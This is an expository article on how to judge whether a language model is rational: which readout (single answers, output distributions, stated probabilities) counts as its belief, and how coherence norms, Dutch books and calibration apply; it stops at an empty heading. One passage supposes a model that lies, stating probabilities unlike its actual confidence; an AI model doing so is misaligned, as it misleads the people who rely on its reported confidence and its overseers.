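# Judging whether a language model is rational: single answers, output distributions or stated probabilities

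## What a language model gives you to judge

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask these assistants for forecasts, diagnoses and advice, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether these systems are rational. Researchers have long asked the same question about human judgement.

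Coherence, or how judgements fit together, is the easiest part of rationality to test in a language model, because an examiner can spot incoherence without knowing which judgements are true. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give two simple examples of incoherence: believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not, and believing that rain has a 90% chance while dry weather has a 60% chance.

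To judge whether a person is rational, an examiner asks some questions and compares the answers. This is harder with a language model because it can give different answers to the same question. A model asked the same question a hundred times may answer "Yes" seventy times and "No" thirty times. If asked for a probability instead, it may write 60%. A single answer, the 70/30 split or the stated 60% could each be treated as the model's judgement, and the same model can be coherent by one of these measures and incoherent by another.

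### From a question to an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives the next token a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the model next gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A model answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and "Darwin" is likely to follow it.

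The software can pick in more than one way. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.33 comes up about a third of the time. Jurafsky and Martin find fault with both: greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, while plain sampling dips too often into the long tail of improbable tokens and produces odd sentences. A common remedy is a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The network gives each token *i* a score *u*, and the temperature τ divides every score before a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

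$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, each one token long, and at temperature 1 the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" 0.10, which is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing the scores by the temperature τ raises those odds to the power 1/τ. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, and "Yes" has probability 81/82, or 0.988. At temperature 2 they shrink to 3 to 1, and "Yes" has probability 0.75. Two runs would therefore give different answers 18% of the time at temperature 1, about 2% at 0.5 and 37.5% at 2, although the network is identical and "Yes" is the more probable answer in all three cases. If someone measures inconsistency by counting disagreements between runs, the result depends on the temperature as well as the model.

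A language model may give different answers to the same text even at a temperature near zero, which in principle amounts to greedy decoding and should always produce the same answer. Anthropic warns in its migration guide for Claude Opus 5 that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models.

Most current models also write something before they answer. Developers reward them in training for solving problems with checkable solutions, and the models learn to produce a chain of reasoning first; Jurafsky and Martin describe this as the default in modern models. The reasoning is sampled text too, and once written it becomes part of the context from which the answer follows. Suppose that half the chains a model might write leave "Yes" with a probability of 0.98 and the other half leave it with 0.10. Someone who looks at the token probability just before the answer will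 find 0.98 or 0.10, depending on the run. The probability that the model ends up answering "Yes" is the average over the chains,

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{Yes} \mid r),$$

which here is 0.54, a number that appears in no single run.

What an outsider can observe depends on the developer. If the developer publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers it runs on, anyone can run the model and read every token probability. Developers of closed models reveal much less. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users cannot set a temperature or get token probabilities when reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models. It turns reasoning on by default in Opus 5 and omits the reasoning text from the response unless the user requests a summary. An examiner of such models can collect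 as many answers as the budget allows but can observe little else.

### Four objects of judgement

Call any way of getting a judgement from a model a readout. Four objects come up again and again in the research.

The simplest thing to judge is a single sampled answer, such as a "Yes" or "No" from one run. The model draws that answer from its output distribution, which is the set of probabilities of all the answers it could give to a fixed prompt under fixed settings. In assistant products, the prompt usually begins with hidden instructions, called the system prompt, so the same question typed into two products can have two different output distributions. When a model answers in one word and without reasoning, its token probabilities very nearly give the output distribution. Otherwise an examiner has to estimate the distribution by running the prompt many times, and the estimate is rough.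 If the true share of "Yes" answers is 70%, an estimate from a hundred runs has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

Anyone judging the model must also decide which strings count as the same answer. Wagner and Abend (2026) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" are different strings that report the same event, so their probabilities need to be added. There is no obvious rule for whether "probably heads" should count as the same answer too.

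A stated credence is a probability that the model writes in its answer, such as "60%". It is also sampled text, so it can change from run to run, though the change may be small. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B for probabilities of stock-market events five times, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes. Finally, an aggregate is a single judgement computed from many sampled answers by majority vote, mean or median.

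An invented example shows how far a model's single answers, output distributions and stated probabilities can diverge. Suppose an examiner asks a model whether a town council will approve a new bridge by the end of June and, in a separate conversation, whether the council will fail to approve it by then. Exactly one must happen.

| Readout | "Will it approve?" | "Will it fail to approve?" | Verdict |
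|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer to each | Yes | Yes | Contradictory |
| Output distribution, probability of "Yes" | 0.70 | 0.40 | Sum is 1.10: incoherent |
| Stated credence, one run of each | 0.60 | 0.40 | Sum is 1.00: coherent |
| Majority vote of 101 answers | Yes | No | Consistent |
| Mean of 101 stated credences | 0.64 | 0.41 | Sum is 1.05: incoherent |

All five rows could describe the same model on the same day. The contradiction in the top row is partly bad luck. With these output distributions, two "Yes" answers turn up in 28% of paired runs (0.70 × 0.40) and two "No" answers in another 18%, so an examiner who tries one pair finds a contradiction 46% of the time. Taking a majority vote over 101 answers hides nearly all of this inconsistency, because the majority is almost always "Yes" on the first question and is "No" on the second about 98% of the time. The coherence of the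 two stated credences was also luck, since the averages do not add up to 1.

A single output distribution, as in the second row, cannot break the rules of probability, because the softmax forces its probabilities to sum to 1. A violation can appear only when someone reads 0.70 and 0.40 as degrees of belief in two propositions and compares them across prompts. Whether they should be read that way is disputed.

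The readouts can also differ when the model is working properly. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that has learned to imitate written text will produce "heads" as often as people write it in such a context, which may have little to do with this coin. A model whose job is to predict the next toss should answer "heads" every time, because it will then be right 60% of the time. If it answered "heads" in 60% of runs and "tails" in the rest, it would be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model asked for the probability of heads should write 60%. Each output is correct for its own task, but someone who takes the predictor's constant "heads" for certainty about the coin may wrongly conclude that the model is overconfident.

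### Three norms of coherence

A verdict also needs a standard, and there are three in common use, for beliefs, for probabilities and for preferences.

Plain beliefs should not contradict one another. The two "Yes" answers about the bridge violate this norm if they count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because no norm of belief applies to it. Finding contradictions in a model's answers does not settle whether the model is irrational or arational.

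Degrees of belief, or credences, have to obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three: every probability lies between 0 and 1; a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has probability 1; and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must therefore sum to 1, so 0.70 and 0.40 violate the axioms.

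The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied these axioms to betting. In his setup, each credence is the price at which its holder will buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event occurs. At prices of 0.70 and 0.40, a bookmaker can sell the holder both tickets on the bridge for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the holder loses ten cents whatever the council does. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, which guarantees a loss to one side at that side's own prices. De Finetti's theorem, as Andrews and Sarkar state it, is that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits one half of this result, that no Dutch book exists against credences that obey the axioms, to independent proofs by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955.

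Real model outputs fail in the same way, though less blatantly. In one case from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in a certain range, 0.3833 to its falling in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 to its falling in either. The first two sum to only 0.7833. Someone could buy tickets on the two separate ranges for 78.33 cents, sell a ticket on the combined range for 81.67 cents, and keep the 3.34-cent difference however the stock moved, because the tickets bought and the ticket sold always pay the same amount. A calculation over all the available bets turns such gaps into a measure of incoherence.

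The Dutch book theorem matters even if nobody loses money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent agent can decline to bet or never meet a clever bookmaker, and that a bookmaker who took the other side of every bet would give the agent a sure gain. Philosophers still disagree about whether being open to a sure loss is enough to make credences irrational. Testing a model requires only the weaker claim that a Dutch book proves no single probability distribution could have produced all the model's numbers.

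Under the norm of transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The classic argument for this norm is the money pump, which Johan Gustafsson sets out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In the book's example, a job candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a dean charges twenty dollars for each swap. The candidate starts with A, trades it for C, then trades C for B, and then B for A. These trades leave the candidate with the original contract and sixty dollars less, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

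If a model has no preference among three options and chooses at random between each pair, with even odds, its three choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time (two of the eight possible patterns). A cycle in single choices is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences until someone has checked how much the choices vary.

### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

None of these norms requires a judgement to be true. Andrews and Sarkar distinguish coherence from accuracy with the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow, and who is coherent but badly wrong. Accuracy compares judgements with what happens. A standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is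 better. If the council approves the bridge, the output distribution's 0.70 scores 0.09 and the stated 0.60 scores 0.16; if it does not, they score 0.49 and 0.36. So the choice of readout also changes how accurate the model appears, and we can't tell which readout is more accurate until the council decides. We can check coherence immediately, even for questions that nobody will be able to settle for years.

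Hofweber and colleagues connect coherence to accuracy using a result by the philosopher James Joyce. For any credences that break the probability axioms, there are others that obey them and have a better Brier score whatever happens. In the bridge example, credences of 0.70 that the council approves and 0.40 that it does not have squared errors that add up to 0.25 if it approves and 0.85 if it does not. Subtracting 0.05 from each credence makes them sum to 1 and lowers the totals to 0.245 and 0.845. This improves the forecast whatever the council decides and requires no knowledge of councils or bridges, but the gain is tiny and the forecast may still be poor.

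More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked fifteen models on both coherence and accuracy and found a rank correlation of 0.91. But average Brier scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the measure of incoherence varied about a hundredfold, so models that were almost equally good at forecasting returns could differ greatly in how coherent their forecasts were.

Calibration, a third property, applies to a set of judgements as a whole. A forecaster is calibrated if claims given a probability of 70% come true about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated and coherent, but the forecasts don't help anyone distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

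Calibration does not guarantee coherence either. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster could alternate between giving rain 0.7 and dry weather 0.5 on one day and giving rain 0.5 and dry weather 0.3 on the next. Over a long period, the claims at 0.7 come true 70% of the time and the claims at 0.3 come true 30% of the time. Half of the claims at 0.5 are for rain and come true 70% of the time, and the other half are for dry weather and come true 30% of the time, so together they come true 50% of the time. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities sum to 1.2 on one day and 0.8 on the next, so a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against the forecaster every day.

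## Choosing which number counts as the model's degree of belief

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 on one question and 0.40 on its negation, its beliefs are incoherent only if those numbers measure belief. Someone could object that the model's real judgement is the 60% it writes when asked, or that the model has no beliefs to measure. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended conflicting accounts of what a model believes, partly because they have different kinds of model in mind.

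### Credence as the probability of assent

Hofweber and colleagues begin by asking whether a language model can believe anything. In their account, a belief, unlike other mental states, is defective if it is false. For example, a person who is not the head chef of a French restaurant makes a mistake by believing they are, but not by imagining it.

Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues. This stage is called pretraining, and a model with no other training is a base model. A base model's internal states do their job if they help it predict the text. The model may contain an accurate picture of the world, but a simpler, false picture would serve its purpose better if that picture predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that nothing in a base model aims at truth, so it has no beliefs and is arational, like a toaster. They add that the training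 text is full of contradictions, which a good model of the text ought to reproduce, whereas people should be coherent because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

Assistants get further training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for. On their view, those states can then be beliefs, the coherence norms apply to them as they apply to ours, and a model that breaks the norms is irrational. They raise the objection that raters can only reward what they believe to be true, but note that human perception faces a similar doubt, since it may connect us only to how the world appears.

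A model with beliefs still needs degrees of belief before anyone can test it against the probability axioms. Hofweber and colleagues propose to get them from token probabilities through what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The evaluator asks "Is it the case that *p*?" and looks at how the model's probability divides among the possible replies. Suppose *p* is the claim that the town council will approve the bridge, and the replies have these probabilities:

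| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.42 |
| Other affirmations, such as "Indeed" | 0.07 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| Other denials, such as "Never" | 0.01 |
| Hedged replies, such as "Probably" | 0.20 |
| Refusals to answer | 0.10 |

If *Q* stands for the evaluator's question, the simplest formula equates the credence, cr, with the probability that "Yes" follows it:

$$cr(p) = P(\text{Yes} \mid Q)$$

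This gives 0.42, which is too low because the model can also agree in other words. So Hofweber and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the replies in a set *AS* of assent sequences, which can be several tokens long:

$$as(p) = \sum_{s \in AS} P(s \mid Q)$$

The sum is 0.49. This is still too low, because some of the remaining probability goes to refusals, which have nothing to do with whether the model expects a bridge. The same sum over a set of dissent sequences gives the dissent probability *ds*(*p*), here 0.21. The credence is the share of assent in the total of assent and dissent:

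$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)} = \frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.21} = 0.70$$

For practical work they suggest an approximation that uses only "Yes" and "No". Here it gives 0.42/0.62, or 0.68.

They hold, as a further norm, that a model that writes "I am certain that *p*" ought to have a high credence in *p*. They leave hedged replies out of the definition of credence because this norm would be hard to test if the hedges helped to determine the credence. The definition also doesn't force the credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1, because then no model could fail that test of coherence. Suppose that, when asked whether the council will fail to approve the bridge, a model assents with probability 0.24 and dissents with probability 0.36. Its credence is then 0.24/0.60, or 0.40. Its credence that the council will approve the bridge is 0.70, so the two sum to 1.10.

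A credence of 0.70 in the bridge is different from a belief that the bridge has a 70% chance. Someone can be 99% sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Likewise, when a model writes "60%", it makes a claim about a probability, and its credence in that claim, by the assent formula, could be high or low.

Hofweber and colleagues hesitate to conclude that an incoherent model is irrational, even if it has been trained to be truthful. The model has also learned from contradictory text, so its contradictions may show that it learned the text well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a model whose developers controlled how incoherent its training text was. Hofweber and colleagues describe companion work that does this with partly synthetic text. The model's probabilities in that work appeared to track the incoherence of the data.

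### Three tasks with different right answers

Wagner and Abend argue that token probabilities should not be used to infer a model's view of the world. Their argument depends on distinguishing three tasks that produce probabilities over the same words.

The first task, distribution estimation, is to match the data. Pretraining adjusts the model's probabilities *p* to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over examples where text *y* followed text *x*. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the source of the data. If people who write about tosses of the biased coin report heads 80% of the time, a perfect base model gives "heads" a probability of 0.80.

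In response prediction, the model is scored on a single answer, so it should give "heads" a probability of 1. In target distribution estimation, the model has to learn the events' probabilities from data that may misrepresent them, and the right probability for heads is 0.60.

A base model's probabilities would match those of real events only if people reported events faithfully and in proportion to how often they happen, which they rarely do. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models lean toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention a banana's color when it is yellow. Changing the prompt can also change the task. A model completing "The keys to the cabinet" should give "are" roughly the probability that it comes next in ordinary text. If a user instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should give "are"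 a probability near 1, provided it is the most common continuation. Other researchers had treated a gap between these two probabilities as a defect in the model.

Training with rewards pushes probability onto the top answer because the reward goes to single answers. Let π be the probability that the model says "heads", and let a correct prediction earn a reward of 1. The expected reward is

$$0.6\,\pi + 0.4\,(1 - \pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\pi,$$

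which keeps rising until π reaches 1. Nothing in the reward favors a 60/40 split. In practice developers add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained distribution, and this stops the model short of certainty. If the penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, the best distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

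where π₀ is the pretrained distribution and *r*(*y*) is the expected reward for answer *y*. Suppose the pretrained model is evenly split between heads and tails. With β at 0.1 the trained model says "heads" with probability 0.88, and with β at 0.05 it does so with probability 0.98. The coin is the same in both cases. The token probability depends on how heavily the developer penalized change, and also on the habits the model had before.

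Wagner and Abend apply this to claims that models are overconfident. One model answers a question about a person's birth date with "March 22, 1958", while another gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. If that date is each model's best guess, both should give it every time, however unsure they are. A model can then generate an answer with probability near 1 and still be very unsure of it. Researchers who compare this probability with how often the answers are correct find a gap and call it a failure of calibration, but Wagner and Abend call the comparison a category error.

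They prefer to have the model write its probabilities, which they call second-order prediction because the output is itself a distribution. Here rewarding single outputs does no harm. If training penalizes a stated probability *q* for heads by its squared error, the expected penalty is

$$0.6\,(1 - q)^2 + 0.4\,q^2,$$

and it is smallest at *q* = 0.6. A model that always writes the single best number therefore writes the probability of heads. Stating probabilities also spares the evaluator from deciding which strings count as reports of heads.

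Wagner and Abend admit that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, and that nobody can list a probability for every story a model might write. They regard poor calibration as a fault in the model's knowledge or reasoning that ordinary further training can reduce. They suggest that a model could also use its reasoning to build an explicit statistical model of the question and take the probabilities from that.

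Their argument is a problem for the assent formula in the very models to which Hofweber and colleagues want to apply it. Coherence norms are supposed to apply to a model once it has been trained for truthfulness, but rewarding correct answers makes token probabilities diverge from confidence. In an election where three candidates each have a one-in-three chance, a model that maximizes its correct answers will say "No" when asked about each candidate separately, and will be right two times out of three. The assent formula therefore gives it a credence near 0 in each of three outcomes, one of which must happen. If the model sold bets at those credences, a bookmaker could buy a ticket on each candidate that pays a dollar if that candidate wins, spend almost nothing, and be certain to collect a dollar. Yet when asked for probabilities, the same model might write "one third" for each candidate,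 which is coherent.

The accuracy argument from the previous section does not help here. It shows that coherent credences are better for an agent whose credences are graded by Brier score. When a model instead gets points for correct "Yes" and "No" answers, the best strategy can be an incoherent pattern of answers, as in the election example.

### What a defender of token probabilities can answer

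A defender can point out that a stated probability is also text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. A base model asked for a percentage will write the sort of percentage people write in that context. Wagner and Abend can reply that training can fix this, but an evaluator needs evidence that a particular developer has fixed it, because otherwise "60%" may be as much an imitation of what people write as "heads" is.

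Stated probabilities also have token probabilities. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to express confidence, has the model write "Confidence:" and then applies a softmax to the scores of the tokens from 0 to 100 that could follow, producing a distribution. If a model has probability 0.5 of writing 60%, 0.3 of writing 70% and 0.2 of writing 90%, a single run could show any of the three, and their mean is 69%. So an evaluator who prefers stated probabilities must still decide whether the belief is the number in one run, the most likely number or the mean. This reply shows that nobody can avoid token probabilities altogether, but it does not support the assent formula, because the 0.5 here is the probability of writing "60" and isn't directly about the bridge.

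Some of the evidence on accuracy favors using token probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence than the confidence recoverable from token probabilities. Other comparisons favor stated confidence, and according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which measure does better can depend on how researchers run the comparison. But a number can predict well whether an answer is correct without being the model's degree of belief.

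The defender might also make a weaker claim, that a higher token probability indicates more confidence even if 0.88 does not mean 88%. In the reward formula above, an answer with a higher expected reward gets a higher probability if the pretrained model gave the answers equal probability. But a ranking supports fewer tests. An evaluator could still object if a model ranked "the council will approve the bridge and finish it by 2030" above "the council will approve the bridge", but could no longer object that 0.70 and 0.40 add up to more than 1.

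Some researchers avoid choosing a single number. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the probability a model assigns to a phrase and a probability it writes in its output as separate observable channels. This is enough for predicting errors, but judging whether a model's beliefs are coherent still requires choosing which channel counts as its degree of belief.

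### Belief as a tendency to sample

Another argument for using the output distribution comes from work on the human mind. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, Icard suggests that many everyday degrees of belief are tendencies to imagine one case rather than another. For example, a person asked whether a room with a window and a lamp also has a chair runs an internal model of rooms, perhaps unconsciously. The strength of the belief is the proportion of runs in which a chair would appear.

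Icard illustrates this with a small network of five connected nodes, for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. Each node switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on which others are on. The chair node is on with probability 0.81 when the window and lamp are held on, and 0.24 when the stove and sink are held on. The network has 80 conditional probabilities of this kind, all implied by a few connection strengths rather than stored separately. This answers the old objection that a mind could not hold so many probabilities.

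Many things can generate outcomes at random without having beliefs, so Icard sets three conditions for counting their probabilities as degrees of belief. The probabilities must capture how plausible things look from the agent's point of view, respond to evidence, and combine with the agent's desires to guide action. Someone who keeps picturing a snake reciting Shakespeare's sonnets will not act as if snakes might do so, so how often they picture it does not measure how strongly they believe it. Likewise, a language model writing a fantasy story tends strongly to produce dragons, but an evaluator should not conclude that it expects to meet one.

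Icard also distinguishes a person's tendency to sample "Yes" from the answer they give. In the simplest rule, a person draws one or more samples and gives the answer that came up most often. If the tendency to sample "Yes" is 0.70, a person who draws one sample says "Yes" 70% of the time, and a person who draws three says it 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). An observer who sees 78% "Yes" answers therefore can't recover the 0.70 without knowing how many samples the person drew. The same difficulty arises with a model that considers several scenarios in its reasoning before it answers.

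On this view, coherence is no longer a norm for degrees of belief, because the tendencies of a single generating process obey the probability axioms automatically, as a roulette wheel's do. People with perfectly coherent tendencies will still contradict themselves, because each answer rests on a few random samples. They may also use different processes for related questions. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people judged that a word was more likely to end in "ing" than to have "n" as its second-to-last letter, although every word that ends in "ing" has "n" in that position. Icard speculates that people may sample the two kinds of word separately and find "ing" words easier to recall. If so, the mistake is in the procedure they use to answer the question.

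The bridge numbers, 0.70 and 0.40, come from two prompts and so from two output distributions, each coherent. Hofweber and colleagues would count the total of 1.10 against the model's rationality, at least if the coherence norm applies to the model. An evaluator following Icard would say that the model answered one question by two procedures that do not match, and would look for what in the wording caused the mismatch.

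Icard acknowledges that sampling does not explain every judgement. Shown a die with five red sides and one green side, any educated adult will predict red every time. If people predicted by imagining a single toss, they would say green one time in six, and if they took the majority of three imagined tosses, they would still say it about 7% of the time. A language model trained to give its best answer would behave like the adults. Its answers would show that it thinks red is more likely, but not that it gives red a probability of 5/6.

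### Reasons to doubt every readout

Perhaps none of these numbers measures the model's degree of belief. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) defends three claims about what researchers mean when they attribute credences to models, whether those credences exist, and whether anyone can measure them.

Keeling and Street claim that researchers are generally speaking literally when they say things like "The model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*." Such a statement could be shorthand for a token probability, but a token probability is about which word comes next, not about a film. It could also refer to a useful number that engineers have extracted without caring whether it reflects belief. Keeling and Street reply that many of these researchers want honest models and worry that a model might merely imitate a well-calibrated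 person. That worry makes sense only if the model has its own confidence to report or misreport.

They find it plausible but unproven that such credences exist. A model's own reports are poor evidence, since it learned to talk from people who have credences. A more promising argument is that credences best explain certain abilities, such as navigating a simulated environment by text commands. Researchers have also used a model's internal activity to predict, with better than chance accuracy, whether a sentence it is processing is true. But a desire-like state that correlated with truth would allow the same prediction. And even if a model internally marks sentences as true or false, those marks might not come in degrees, as credences do.

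Keeling and Street argue that the usual measurements of models' credences could be generally false even if models do have credences. A model samples each stated probability at random, so whether a single report matches its credence depends on chance. Asking repeatedly reduces this problem, but the answers depend on settings that the user controls. In the bridge example, the credence computed from "Yes" and "No" alone is 0.68 at temperature 1, 0.82 at temperature 0.5 and 0.59 at temperature 2, and it is hard to believe that changing the temperature changes the model's opinion. Sampling only from the most likely tokens causes a similar distortion. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and sampling from the full distribution, because these settings reflect what the model learned in training.

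Even at those settings, they say, nobody has explained why a model with a credence of 0.95 should name Fincher in 95 runs out of 100. Icard's account would explain this if a model's credences were its tendencies to sample, but Wagner and Abend's argument gives a reason to expect reward training to break the link between credence and frequency.

Keeling and Street also consider a formula of the same form as Hofweber and colleagues' and reject it. The formula includes "Yes" and "No" because they express attitudes to the claim, and excludes irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" because they do not. But "probably" and "unsure" express attitudes too, so excluding them is arbitrary. Including them raises another problem, because the confidence a word expresses and the probability of the model producing that word are on different scales. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability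 of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

In the bridge example, leaving out the hedges gives a credence of 0.70. Counting them all as assent would raise it to 0.77, and if they were all "probably not" and counted as dissent, it would fall to 0.54. A more cautious model could give "Probably" a probability of 0.98, "Yes" 0.015 and "No" 0.005. The assent formula would then give it a credence of 0.75 based on 2% of its replies, ignoring the reply it nearly always gives. Hofweber and colleagues have a good reason to keep hedges separate if they want to compare them with the credence, but that does not show that the remaining replies measure strength of belief.

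Questions that mean the same thing, such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight ...", can also produce different probabilities. A formula tied to one wording therefore favors it arbitrarily. An evaluator could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street say that averaging would also need a justification.

A researcher who infers a model's beliefs from a readout therefore needs to justify that inference, though none of this proves that any readout is wrong. An evaluator can avoid having to do so by making only the weaker claim that a Dutch book supports, which is about the model's numbers rather than its beliefs.

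### Looking for belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model, rather than at its output, for a tag that marks sentences as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and that affects what the model writes. An economist can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering a dollar if the event they pick happens, but a language model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it. Researchers with access to the model's weights can instead read and edit everything that happens inside it. They usually try to decode the tag with a probe, a small separate model that takes the internal activity as input.

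They propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The decoded beliefs should be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model succeeds.
- **Coherence.** They should roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, extend to combinations of sentences, and stay the same when the wording changes. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
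- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and people, so that researchers can use it on subjects where they do not know the answers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces text.

Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe can score well without tracking truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained on plain statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve on a balanced set. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, since the sentences that are true in an imaginary world are consistent with each other too. Herrmann and Levinstein cite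 weak evidence against uniformity from other researchers, who found that the internal direction marking truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

Researchers test whether a model uses an internal representation by changing it. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, and a researcher then edits its internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it relied on the representation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines the same question for confidence. Models' behavior also provides more evidence now than it did when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that language models do no long-term planning. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* notes that models increasingly work as agents, and compares the probabilities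 they report in diagnosis problems with the actions they take.

Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence part of the test for having beliefs, whereas Hofweber and colleagues make it a standard that beliefs can fail to meet. If a model's numbers are wildly incoherent, Hofweber and colleagues can call the model irrational, provided its training gave it the aim of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein would instead take the numbers as a sign that the evaluator has not found a belief. They allow for mild incoherence, since people are incoherent too, but they set no threshold for how much incoherence rules out belief.

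### What to measure, and on which models

The accounts lead to different measurements, and each has a kind of model for which its measurement is unavailable or uninformative.

| Account | What to measure | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hofweber and colleagues | Assent as a share of assent plus dissent, for a claim and its negation | Base models, which no coherence norm binds; models that can lie; models trained to put nearly all probability on their best answer |
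| Wagner and Abend | The probability the model writes for each possible event | Models with little training in reporting probabilities, including base models; outputs too long or varied to list |
| Icard | The shares of different answers over many runs, allowing for how many samples lie behind each answer | Models that always give the likeliest answer |
| Keeling and Street | Any of these readouts, at temperature 1 and without cutting off unlikely tokens, and with no assumption that it reveals belief | Closed models whose sampling settings the evaluator cannot control |
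| Herrmann and Levinstein | An internal representation that meets the four criteria, with edits to check that the model uses it | Models with secret weights; models that track truth differently in each subject |

When a model reasons before it answers, the evaluator has to estimate the probability of assent from repeated runs, so the assent formula requires the same data as Icard's account. With the bridge probabilities, a hundred runs would yield about 49 assents, 21 dissents and 30 hedges or refusals. The credence is still 0.70, but its standard error is about 5.5 percentage points because the estimate uses only the 70 runs that ended in assent or dissent.

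If a model can lie, its answers alone can't establish what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues limit their formula to revealed belief for this reason, and stated probabilities are no more reliable. A model that is 90% confident the bridge will be approved could state a 20% chance that it will be and an 80% chance that it won't. Those numbers would pass a coherence test because they add up to 100%.

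## Deciding whether different answers to one question are a failure

Suppose someone asks a model in ten separate conversations whether the council will approve the bridge, and it answers "Yes" seven times and "No" three times. Commercial models often vary like this. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same prompts on 14 commercial deployments. None gave identical outputs across runs for every prompt, and twelve changed at least one label in their assessments. An evaluator could conclude that such a model contradicts itself, or only that it is unsure and the software draws its answers at random.

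### The case for a contradiction

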